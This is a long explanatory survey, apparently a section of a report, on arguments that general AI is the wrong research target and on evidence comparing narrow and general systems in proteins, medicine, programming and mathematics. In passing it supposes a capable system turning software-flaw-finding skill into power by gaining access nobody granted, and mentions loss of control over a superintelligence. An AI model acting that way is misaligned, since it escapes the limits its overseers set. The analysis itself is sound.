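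Liability is the best reply to people who think demand makes general AI inevitable, but it has an obvious gap. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so its expected bill is only $200 million a year, the same amount autonomy earns it. For a smaller company, the expected bill is lower still and autonomy is profitable again. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents of this size, but no insurer could cover the loss of control over a superintelligence, after which there might be no courts to order payment. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He wants it mainly because governments could introduce it quickly, while they negotiate the caps and set up the licensing system.

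## The view that general intelligence is the wrong research target

Many AI researchers object to AGI as a goal without fearing a catastrophe. Some find the concept too vague to guide research. Others think that reaching it would change little by itself, or that specialised systems would be better and cheaper. Most of these critics, unlike the people who want AGI to wait, don't want AI research to slow down.

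People who think general intelligence is the wrong research target may well be in the majority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. When asked to choose, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

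The wording makes this result look stronger than it is. Hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a person who wants AGI built carefully could choose either answer. Most respondents didn't want AGI to be the priority, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until developers had full control over its safety.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against AGI as a research goal. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

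Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first "the illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, but OpenAI's public charter doesn't mention profits. An investor and a legislator who both support "AGI" may therefore be supporting different projects.

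A vague goal also "supercharges" bad science, because nobody can say which experimental results would count against claims about it. In one case, researchers claimed that a model showed signs of "imagination" because it could connect objects with their wider visual setting. That ability may be useful, but showing that it resembles human imagination takes a separate argument.

The third trap is presuming value-neutrality, which means treating a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of "universal intelligence", a proposed mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. They argue that intelligence is like health because any definition of it includes a view about which abilities are desirable. For instance, the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives mathematics and auditory processing ten points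 each, but no experiment could show that the two deserve equal weight.

In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide what researchers work on. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel happened to be available, after most of the field had neglected it for decades. Today researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even the ARC tests, whose designers meant them as a corrective, can avoid this. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores gives that doubt some support.

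Developers take on "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term is modelled on technical debt, the shortcuts in code that take more work to fix later. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system advertised for every environment has none. A hospital that buys such a system must then do the testing the developer skipped.

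The last trap, normalised exclusion, is leaving out people who would be affected or who know the subject. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite large technology companies' image-recognition software, which mistook Black people for gorillas, a failure that persisted more than eight years after users first reported it. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because few organisations can afford the computing power, and because claims that AI can replace experts often reach the press without comment from those experts.

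However, the image software was a narrow system, and benchmark-chasing is just as common in narrow research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give good examples of the traps they describe, but they don't compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't, so they can't show how much harm the goal adds. Their case is strongest on generality debt, which follows directly from wanting a system that does everything.

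### What they would do instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more precisely, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more people a say in choosing them. For example, "AI for medicine" might become "halve the number of tumours that rural clinics miss on chest scans", which a clinic could check. Pursuing many goals and methods would mean dividing computing power more evenly among lines of research instead of spending most of it on AGI. The people with a say would include users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

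If the field still wants one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. They defend this goal, which sounds even vaguer than AGI, by arguing that there are established ways to test whether a technology helps patients or consumers but no agreed way to test for AGI.

One could also keep AGI as the goal and improve the definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with having untangled some of the disagreements, and concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They reject this option mainly because "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that people will exaggerate however careful the definition is. Events so far support them. Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had arrived without naming any test, although Hendrycks and colleagues had already published a precise one.

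### Why AGI may not be a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that it hardly matters when somebody builds AGI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduced the essay by describing the treatment of AGI as a milestone as "seductive but misguided".

Some critics of AGI as a research target contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and its use immediately changed the world. They argue that AGI would have neither property. No particular level of capability has special significance, and a system that reached a given level would not transform the economy on the day of its release.

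The second point rests on their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people's decisions to use the products), each of which has its own speed limit. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread because firms had to train staff and reorganise their work. A technology that is "normal" in this sense can still be important. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but even 3% makes an economy more than four times as large after 50 years.

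Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people give it, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They complain that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his definition of "powerful AI". Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, whereas ordering materials and directing people depend on what people allow the system to do. On this account, an AI could know more than any medical researcher and still not be able to do the researcher's job, because people shouldn't and won't let it run large experiments on patients. People can therefore keep AI as a tool, however capable it is, by not giving it that kind of power.

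This is a useful correction to the idea that a very intelligent system automatically takes charge, but it applies only as long as the limits on the system hold. A system that is good at finding flaws in software might turn that capability into power by gaining access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives to keep AI under adequate oversight, reinforced by regulation where necessary. OpenAI's decision to abandon the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns fits that expectation, but it is a single case and concerned a product rather than the company's internal use.

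Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan explained in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. This limits the claim that AGI is "not actionable", since particular capabilities can be milestones even if AGI is not. A bank would have urgent work to do if it learned that a model could break into banking software, even though an announcement of "AGI" would give it nothing to act on.

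### How their predictions have fared

Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 is out of date. They said that OpenAI's o3, then its newest model, could handle only tasks where mistakes did little harm, and pointed out that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Agents such as GPT-6 Astra are clearly much better now, but that doesn't show that customers can trust them with their money.

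Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in May 2026, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. The agents may also have copied an existing system, since simple operating systems are a common student project. Even so, Kapoor and his colleagues write that the experiment adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

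Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because collecting data and paying for computation would hold it back. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and attributed this mostly to AI. That counts against a strong version of their doubt, but the speed-up is far from unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor had added "We could be wrong about this" and called for early-warning systems, and METR's investigation is close to what they asked for.

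The prediction of slow economic change has held so far. In his exchange with Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson agreed that growth had been average, that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are only weak evidence for a forecast covering decades, since they would look much the same shortly before a sudden change.

### Adaptability instead of generality

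*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the "general" in AGI. It argues that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. It says people think of themselves as all-round thinkers because they don't notice the many things they cannot do.

Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Today it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess.

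Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about actual people, but most definitions of AGI require only that a machine match human breadth, which it could do whether or not that breadth counts as "general".

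Goldfeder and colleagues base their technical argument partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. They therefore expect a system specialised in proteins to do better on proteins than one that also folds laundry, unless the second system contains something like a specialist.

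The no-free-lunch theorem concerns performance across all possible problems, including ones without any pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one system could still be very good at all of them. Negative transfer, where training on one task worsens performance on another, is a better reason to specialise, but it has to be measured case by case because training on several related tasks can also help.

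Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation perform best. They agree that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

One proposed alternative to AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and also learn useful tasks they can't. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Suppose two systems reach the same standard in tax accounting, but one needs ten hours of practice and the other a thousand. A checklist of skills would score them equally, while the proposed measure would score the first much higher.

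Speed of learning is a sensible measure, and using it avoids an endless list of tests. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which ones are useful. The measure may also favour the general systems they criticise. A system that already knows some law and arithmetic will learn tax accounting faster than one that knows only proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend starting with "generic knowledge" learned from unlabelled data.

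This research target is more ambitious than AGI. A system that can learn to outperform people at everything they do, and then go beyond that, would meet many definitions of superintelligence once it had done the learning. Someone who wanted to defer AGI for safety reasons would have at least as much reason to defer this. Even if the proposal is read as a plan for a single learning method that produces many separate specialists, the method would then be the general system.

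### Errors that add up

Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that long tasks will be "brittle" for today's language models, which produce text one piece at a time and build on what they have already written. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong and no mistake is repaired, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

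The results of 2026 have weakened this claim more than any other in the section. METR's time horizons had reached many hours by May, and Google's agents processed 2.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) while building their operating system. The formula allows for long tasks if the error rate is low enough. A model with an error rate of about 0.07% per step would complete 1,000 steps half the time, and each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. Agents can also run a program, see that it fails and correct it, so one mistake need not make the whole task fail.

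GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is also awkward for Goldfeder and colleagues, because learning unfamiliar games is close to what they want to measure. They hoped a different kind of research would produce quick adaptation to unseen tasks, but a general frontier model achieved it, at least in games.

### A society of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how specialised systems could replace one large model. It calls each specialist a domain-specific superintelligence, a small language model that outperforms human experts in one field.

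To build a small specialised model, developers first extract a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from reliable sources such as textbooks. A medical graph might record that drug A acts on protein B, and that protein B is overactive in disease C. Together, these links suggest that drug A may treat disease C. A program turns thousands of such chains into practice questions with worked reasoning, and developers train the model on them. They can then reward the model when its reasoning follows the links in the graph, so people don't have to mark every step.

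Members of the same Princeton group have tried this in medicine. A model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on more than 24,000 such questions, beat larger general models on a test of 3,675 medical questions. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on chains of one to three links handled chains of four and five, and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one field with unusually well-organised knowledge. Belova and colleagues declare that the group has applied for patents on the methods.

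Most real problems need several specialist models. In the proposed "society", a small model called the orchestrator divides up each request and sends each part to the right specialist. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it would first get an assessment of how well the kidneys are working from the kidney specialist, because the drug specialist needs that to assess whether a medicine is safe. The specialists can also send queries to one another. A final stage then compares their answers with clinical guidelines and passes the case to a person if the answers conflict or are too uncertain. Developers could update the drug specialist without retraining the rest.

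Belova and colleagues say such a society could approach the breadth of AGI as it gained members, so one giant model would no longer be "the necessary endpoint of AI research". They reject AGI in the form of a single model, but they want much the same range of abilities, built from parts.

### Energy and cost

The argument for small models is largely about energy. A company trains a model once but uses energy to run it every day. If training took 50 gigawatt-hours and users sent a billion requests a day at one watt-hour each, running the model would use as much energy in 50 days as training it did. Belova and colleagues cite an estimate that running models already accounts for 80% to 90% of AI computing. They want small, specialised models to do most of this work, often on the user's own phone or laptop.

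| Set-up | Length of the request | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (8 billion parameters) on a laptop | 64 tokens in | under 0.001 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out | 3 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's Azure | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out | 7 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own computers | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out | 29 Wh |

Belova and colleagues warn against calculating a ratio from the first and last rows, whose requests are very different. The long request contains about 180 times as much text, and adjusting for that alone would reduce the apparent energy saving from about 37,000 times to about 200 times. The laptop model is also much less capable than DeepSeek-R1. The same DeepSeek model used four times as much energy on one company's computers as on another's, so a good part of the waste does not come from generality.

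Their price comparison has a similar weakness, because both models in it are general. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek-R1 cost about $2.19 at launch, roughly one-eleventh as much. The gap shows that general AI can become much cheaper, which makes it harder for specialised models to compete on price.

Belova and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance to energy and cost. This rule is reasonable if, as they say elsewhere, a model must first be good enough for its job. Without that condition, the rule could favour a much less accurate model. One that diagnoses 60% of cases correctly at a cost of 1 scores 60, while one that gets 90% right at a cost of 10 scores only 9. Belova and colleagues also admit that cheaper AI may not save energy overall, because people will use more of it.

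Their claim that current models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding needs revising. The ARC-AGI-3 games belong to neither field, and Anthropic's agents did well at reducing measurable alignment failures. But a computer could score the results in both cases, and similar agents failed to satisfy expert reviewers on open research questions. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to fields where answers are easy to check.

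### If general systems arrive anyway

OpenAI might build the same systems even if it deleted "AGI" from its charter. Its customers would still want one assistant that can write, browse and program, and training on more data with more computation would probably still broaden what its models can do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address their advice to researchers, who can change what they study, which papers they accept and how they allocate public computing power. They acknowledge that industry has a strong advantage in setting the field's goals because it owns most of the large computers. Their advice could therefore change much academic research while leaving frontier models largely unchanged.

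Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour systems suited to their task, and Belova and colleagues expect energy use and cost to do the same. If they are right, general models will lose customers even if companies still call general intelligence their goal. Otherwise, companies are unlikely to sell a worse or more expensive product just because researchers have changed their goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most robust answer, because they expect capabilities to keep increasing and don't rely on anyone giving up the goal. They think the important decisions are about deployment, including which permissions a system gets, who supervises it and how to help society withstand misuse. Those decisions would remain even if general models arrived as a by-product. Their position also gives little support to anyone who wants to defer AGI, since they oppose most attempts to restrict what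 companies may release and would rather spend the effort on defences.

Abandoning the goal could still affect how governments behave. Many people describe the United States and China as racing to AGI because they think the winner will dominate the world. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI knowledge spreads between countries within months, and that the country that uses AI best will gain more than the one that invents it first. A government that believed this would have less reason to hurry and less to fear from an agreement to slow down. But dropping the term "AGI" would not be enough if the government kept racing. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote a speaker who promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon", then said the real goal was artificial superintelligence.

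## Whether narrower systems can do the same work as general ones

People who want AGI to wait and people who think it is the wrong target both expect narrower systems to do much of the work AGI would do. If those systems can, competition is also a weaker reason to build AGI.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) write in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI systems in any particular field today are general ones that are fairly good at everything. This fairly describes programming and mathematics, but it is wrong about protein structure. Almost no comparison between specialised and general systems isolates the effect of breadth, because the two usually also differ in size, age and amount of training.

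### Proteins and weather

In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. Scientists treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result, and AlphaFold's median was 92.4.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. It compares a protein's chemical sequence with related sequences from other species, because two positions that tend to change together as the sequences evolve are probably touching in the folded protein. The network has fewer than 100 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model has. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it is still limited to molecular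 biology.

Narrow systems have also succeeded at weather forecasting. DeepMind trained GenCast on about 40 years of weather records, and in 2024 it beat the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. It produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip.

In both fields, governments and universities had spent decades collecting measurements in a standard format, and researchers can eventually check their predictions against the right answer. The data are also not prose, and training a language model on every novel and law report teaches it very little about how a chain of amino acids folds, so breadth gives it no obvious advantage.

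AlphaFold does only one step of a biologist's work. A general agent can run it as a tool with the same accuracy, so a good narrow system also makes general agents more useful.

### Finance and medicine

Specialisation has done less well where the work is reading and writing. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg built its own language model for finance, BloombergGPT, with 50 billion parameters. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. But GPT-4, which had no special financial training, soon did better than BloombergGPT on several of the same public tests.

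This is weaker evidence against specialisation than people often assume. Bloomberg trained its model on both financial and general text, so it was not a purely financial model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training budget, but both were almost certainly much larger than Bloomberg's. The comparison mainly shows that a company with good data of its own can still lose to a competitor that spends far more on computation.

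A medical comparison from the same year is more informative because it keeps the general model's weights fixed and changes only how people question it. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) used a prompting method called Medprompt to test GPT-4 against specialist models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 on nine sets of medical questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method's three parts. For each new question, a program finds similar questions that already have answers and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 then reasons step by step, following worked examples it wrote itself. Finally, it answers several times with the options in a different order each time, and the program combines the answers.

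With Medprompt, GPT-4 achieved the best result on all nine sets. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored just over 90%, passing that mark for the first time, and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist. This implies that the specialist scored a little over 86%, about four percentage points lower. Medprompt also used about a tenth as many model calls as the specialist's method.

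Nobody gave GPT-4 the same specialist training to see whether it would improve further, so the result does not show that such training is useless. The ranking has also changed since then, as the Princeton group's results with small medical models show. Multiple-choice questions are a convenient test for either side, but they leave out most of what a doctor does, starting with working out what to ask.

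### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a general model with a specialised one in unusual detail. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, and specialised it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialised model, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming problems and a strategy designed by hand.

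For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the surrounding software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on every input. Correct programs must give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways, so programs in a large group are more likely to be correct. The software then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs, the same limit that human contestants had.

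OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general successor to o1 with much more reinforcement learning and no hand-designed strategy for programming. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce.

| System | Rating on CodeForces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
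| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | not reported |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | not reported |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, above the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal. It could therefore write good programs but could not reliably pick them out. o3 had learned a way to pick them out without being instructed to. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' outputs.

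OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning made the hand-built strategy unnecessary, which agrees with Sutton's bitter lesson. But o3 had more training than o1-ioi as well as less specialisation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Specialisation seems to have helped a lot, raising o1's rating by 541 points, slightly more than half the gap between o1 and o3. About three-quarters of that gain came from the software around the model rather than from the extra training. OpenAI does not report what o3 would have scored with the same software.

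Hand-built strategies came back a few months later. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level at IOI 2025. They too generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the training, with selected problems, artificial examples and rewards for programs that run correctly.

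Specialisation therefore seems to work best as a substitute for a stronger model. A team that can't train or afford the next frontier model can get some of the same performance by tailoring an older one, at least until the next general model overtakes it. Being overtaken matters less to someone who wants developers to stop making more general models, because under a pause there would be no next model.

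### Two Mathematical Olympiads

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so it could train on a huge number of problems without a person marking its answers. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

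A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, and it finished within the contest's time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35.

The general systems were more convenient and scored higher, although on a different set of problems. But DeepMind had trained that version of Gemini on additional theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on Olympiad problems. AlphaProof contained a language model that had been trained on general text before it was trained in Lean. Both systems therefore combined broad early training with extensive mathematical training, and the main change was in how people used them.

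### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. The correction means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but it can't explain so large a difference.

Most research mathematics requires a proof rather than an answer. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, points out that checking a proof written in ordinary language is extremely labour-intensive. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, provided somebody has stated the problem correctly. Suppose the problem is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the person writing the Lean version accidentally puts "some" instead of "every". Lean will then accept 4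 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof.

OpenAI has tested its newest models on unsolved problems all year. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The solution took an unreleased model about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

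*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions are roughly 6% of the total. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each success would really cost about ten times as much, which is still cheap for a mathematical discovery.

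Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. One of these results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on the centre line of a strip. The new result shows that none of them lie in the outermost eighth of the strip on either side. The proof is 199 pages long, but the statement in Lean is nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake about what the computer has checked. By contrast, the manuscript on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed at the time.

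That kind of dependence has already caused problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error, along with two others that built on it. OpenAI repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

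A sound Lean certificate can still cause confusion if it verifies a different argument from the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes result. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper. Mathematicians who read the paper are therefore studying an argument that no computer has checked.

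Even with generous allowance for errors, no specialised system had produced anything like this by the time of the 2024 Olympiad. OpenAI calls the model behind it an "internal frontier model", which suggests a general system but doesn't show how much of its training was in mathematics. OpenAI's release also doesn't compare it with a model trained only on mathematics with the same amount of computation. Mathematics would be one of the best subjects for such a specialised model, because Lean can check unlimited practice proofs, as it did for AlphaProof.

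### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues ask why it may be hard to train a strong narrow model from scratch. They built an artificial task from strings of ones and zeros, with four simple versions that each use their own four positions in the string. In each simple version, the network must say whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. In the combined version, it must say whether the number of ones across all 16 positions is odd or even.

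The combined version is very hard to learn directly. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions guesses right only half the time, because the last digit can flip the answer. The 64 positions allow about 490 trillion possible sets of 16 but only 635,376 possible sets of four. A network that has learned the four simple versions can work out whether each group is odd or even, then combine those four results instead of 16 digits.

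Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined version alone, with up to two billion examples each, and none of them learned it. When they mixed in the four simple versions in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined version, mostly within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of those examples were of the combined version, so the successful networks had seen far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

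A language model trained only on tax law could fail for a similar reason. It might need arithmetic, ordinary English and some knowledge of how businesses work before it could make use of the tax documents, and general text supplies all of these. This may be part of why general models are so good at narrow jobs.

But the simple tasks that helped were components of the hard one. The experiment therefore supports training a specialist system on everything its subject depends on, which could be much less than everything. Michaud and colleagues did notice some benefit from breadth that did not come from combining simpler skills. They also describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Nobody knows how many prerequisites a subject like medicine or law has.

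### Cutting a general model down

A developer could instead train a general model and remove the parts a job doesn't need. This is hard because skills are usually spread across many neurons, and one neuron often contributes to several unrelated skills.

Pruning removes neurons from a network one group at a time. Researchers switch off each neuron, measure how much worse the network gets at the skill they want to keep, and delete the neurons that matter least. They then train the remaining network briefly on that skill to repair the damage.

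Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks that had learned two separate composite tasks, removing as much as they could while preserving the first task. They could often still recover some ability at the second. How entangled the tasks were depended heavily on the random seed used for training. A network pruned this way may look narrow in tests but regain a supposedly deleted skill after a little more training.

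They had more success when they first retrained the network with a penalty on its connections. Training then minimises

L + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖

where L is the error on the wanted task, θ_g stands for all the connections of neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is their overall size and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Every neuron now has a cost, so one that does nothing for the wanted task shrinks towards zero. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the second task at any level of pruning.

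Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the large model's answers on the chosen subject. The small network learns from the large one's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than a single right answer. If the large model gives a blurred digit a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 25% chance of being a 9, the small network also learns that the two digits look alike.

Michaud and colleagues found that pruning a general digit-reader to recognise handwritten even digits took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach 97% accuracy at a given size. They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by repair training again beat both alternatives, though they call this finding tentative. After repair training, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed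 least relevant to Python. If Llama had separate Python neurons, random removal should have done much worse.

The pruned language model was smaller, but it was not tested to see whether it had lost its other abilities. A small model that can still answer questions about Roman history is not yet narrow, and someone worried about dangerous skills would need to know which ones remained. Pruning and distillation also both require a general model to start from. They are cheap ways to get a specialised model once a general one exists, but they do not help anyone who hopes to avoid building one.

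Data filtering removes unwanted material from the text before a model is trained on it. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering would protect less well against a user who could find that information with a search engine.

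This result is much better than any achieved by pruning, but it serves a different purpose. Filtering out one dangerous subject produces a general model with a gap in its knowledge, not a specialist that knows only one subject. Filtering the training data down to one subject would also remove the prerequisites for learning it. Filtering out a single subject mostly avoids this problem, which makes it the more practical method for now.

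Whether better methods could extract a whole profession's skills from a general model depends on how the model works internally. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model's apparent generality may come from a very large collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, in which case developers should be able to transfer the ones they need. Or it may come from a single method of reasoning that applies to everything. A specialist as strong as the general model would then have to contain that method, and with it most of what makes the general model capable of other tasks.

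### Where specialists hold their own

Narrow systems do well where data are abundant and answers are easy to check, and many people think open-ended work needs general ones. Predicting protein structures, forecasting weather, competitive programming and writing Lean proofs all offer plenty of practice with reliable scoring. But general models have made their greatest gains in the last two of these, so checkable answers help both kinds of system.

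Problems involving proteins and weather can be solved from measurements, without reading text. Broad training on text has helped most in finance, medicine, programming and mathematics, where people state the problems in language and the answers draw on many subjects.

There is less evidence on open-ended work. A narrow system can't choose which disease to study or notice that a client has asked the wrong question, because nobody can define a score to train it on. General models can attempt such work, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions, expert reviewers rejected both papers the agents wrote. General systems have the advantage mainly because no narrow systems compete with them, and people still do most of the work.

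It also matters whether the product is narrow or the model inside it is. A hospital's note-taking program may do only one job, yet run on a model that can also write software and plan a holiday. The contest programming systems o1-ioi and gpt-oss-120b were narrow only in the first sense. AlphaFold's model is itself narrow, so changing its settings can't make it do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

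Outside the natural sciences, much of the evidence for specialisation concerns narrow products built on general models. These products can give customers cheap, well-tested tools, and they suit anyone who would be content to freeze general models at their present level and build on them. They do much less for people who fear the general model itself, since the company that owns it, or a thief who copies it, can remove the restrictions.

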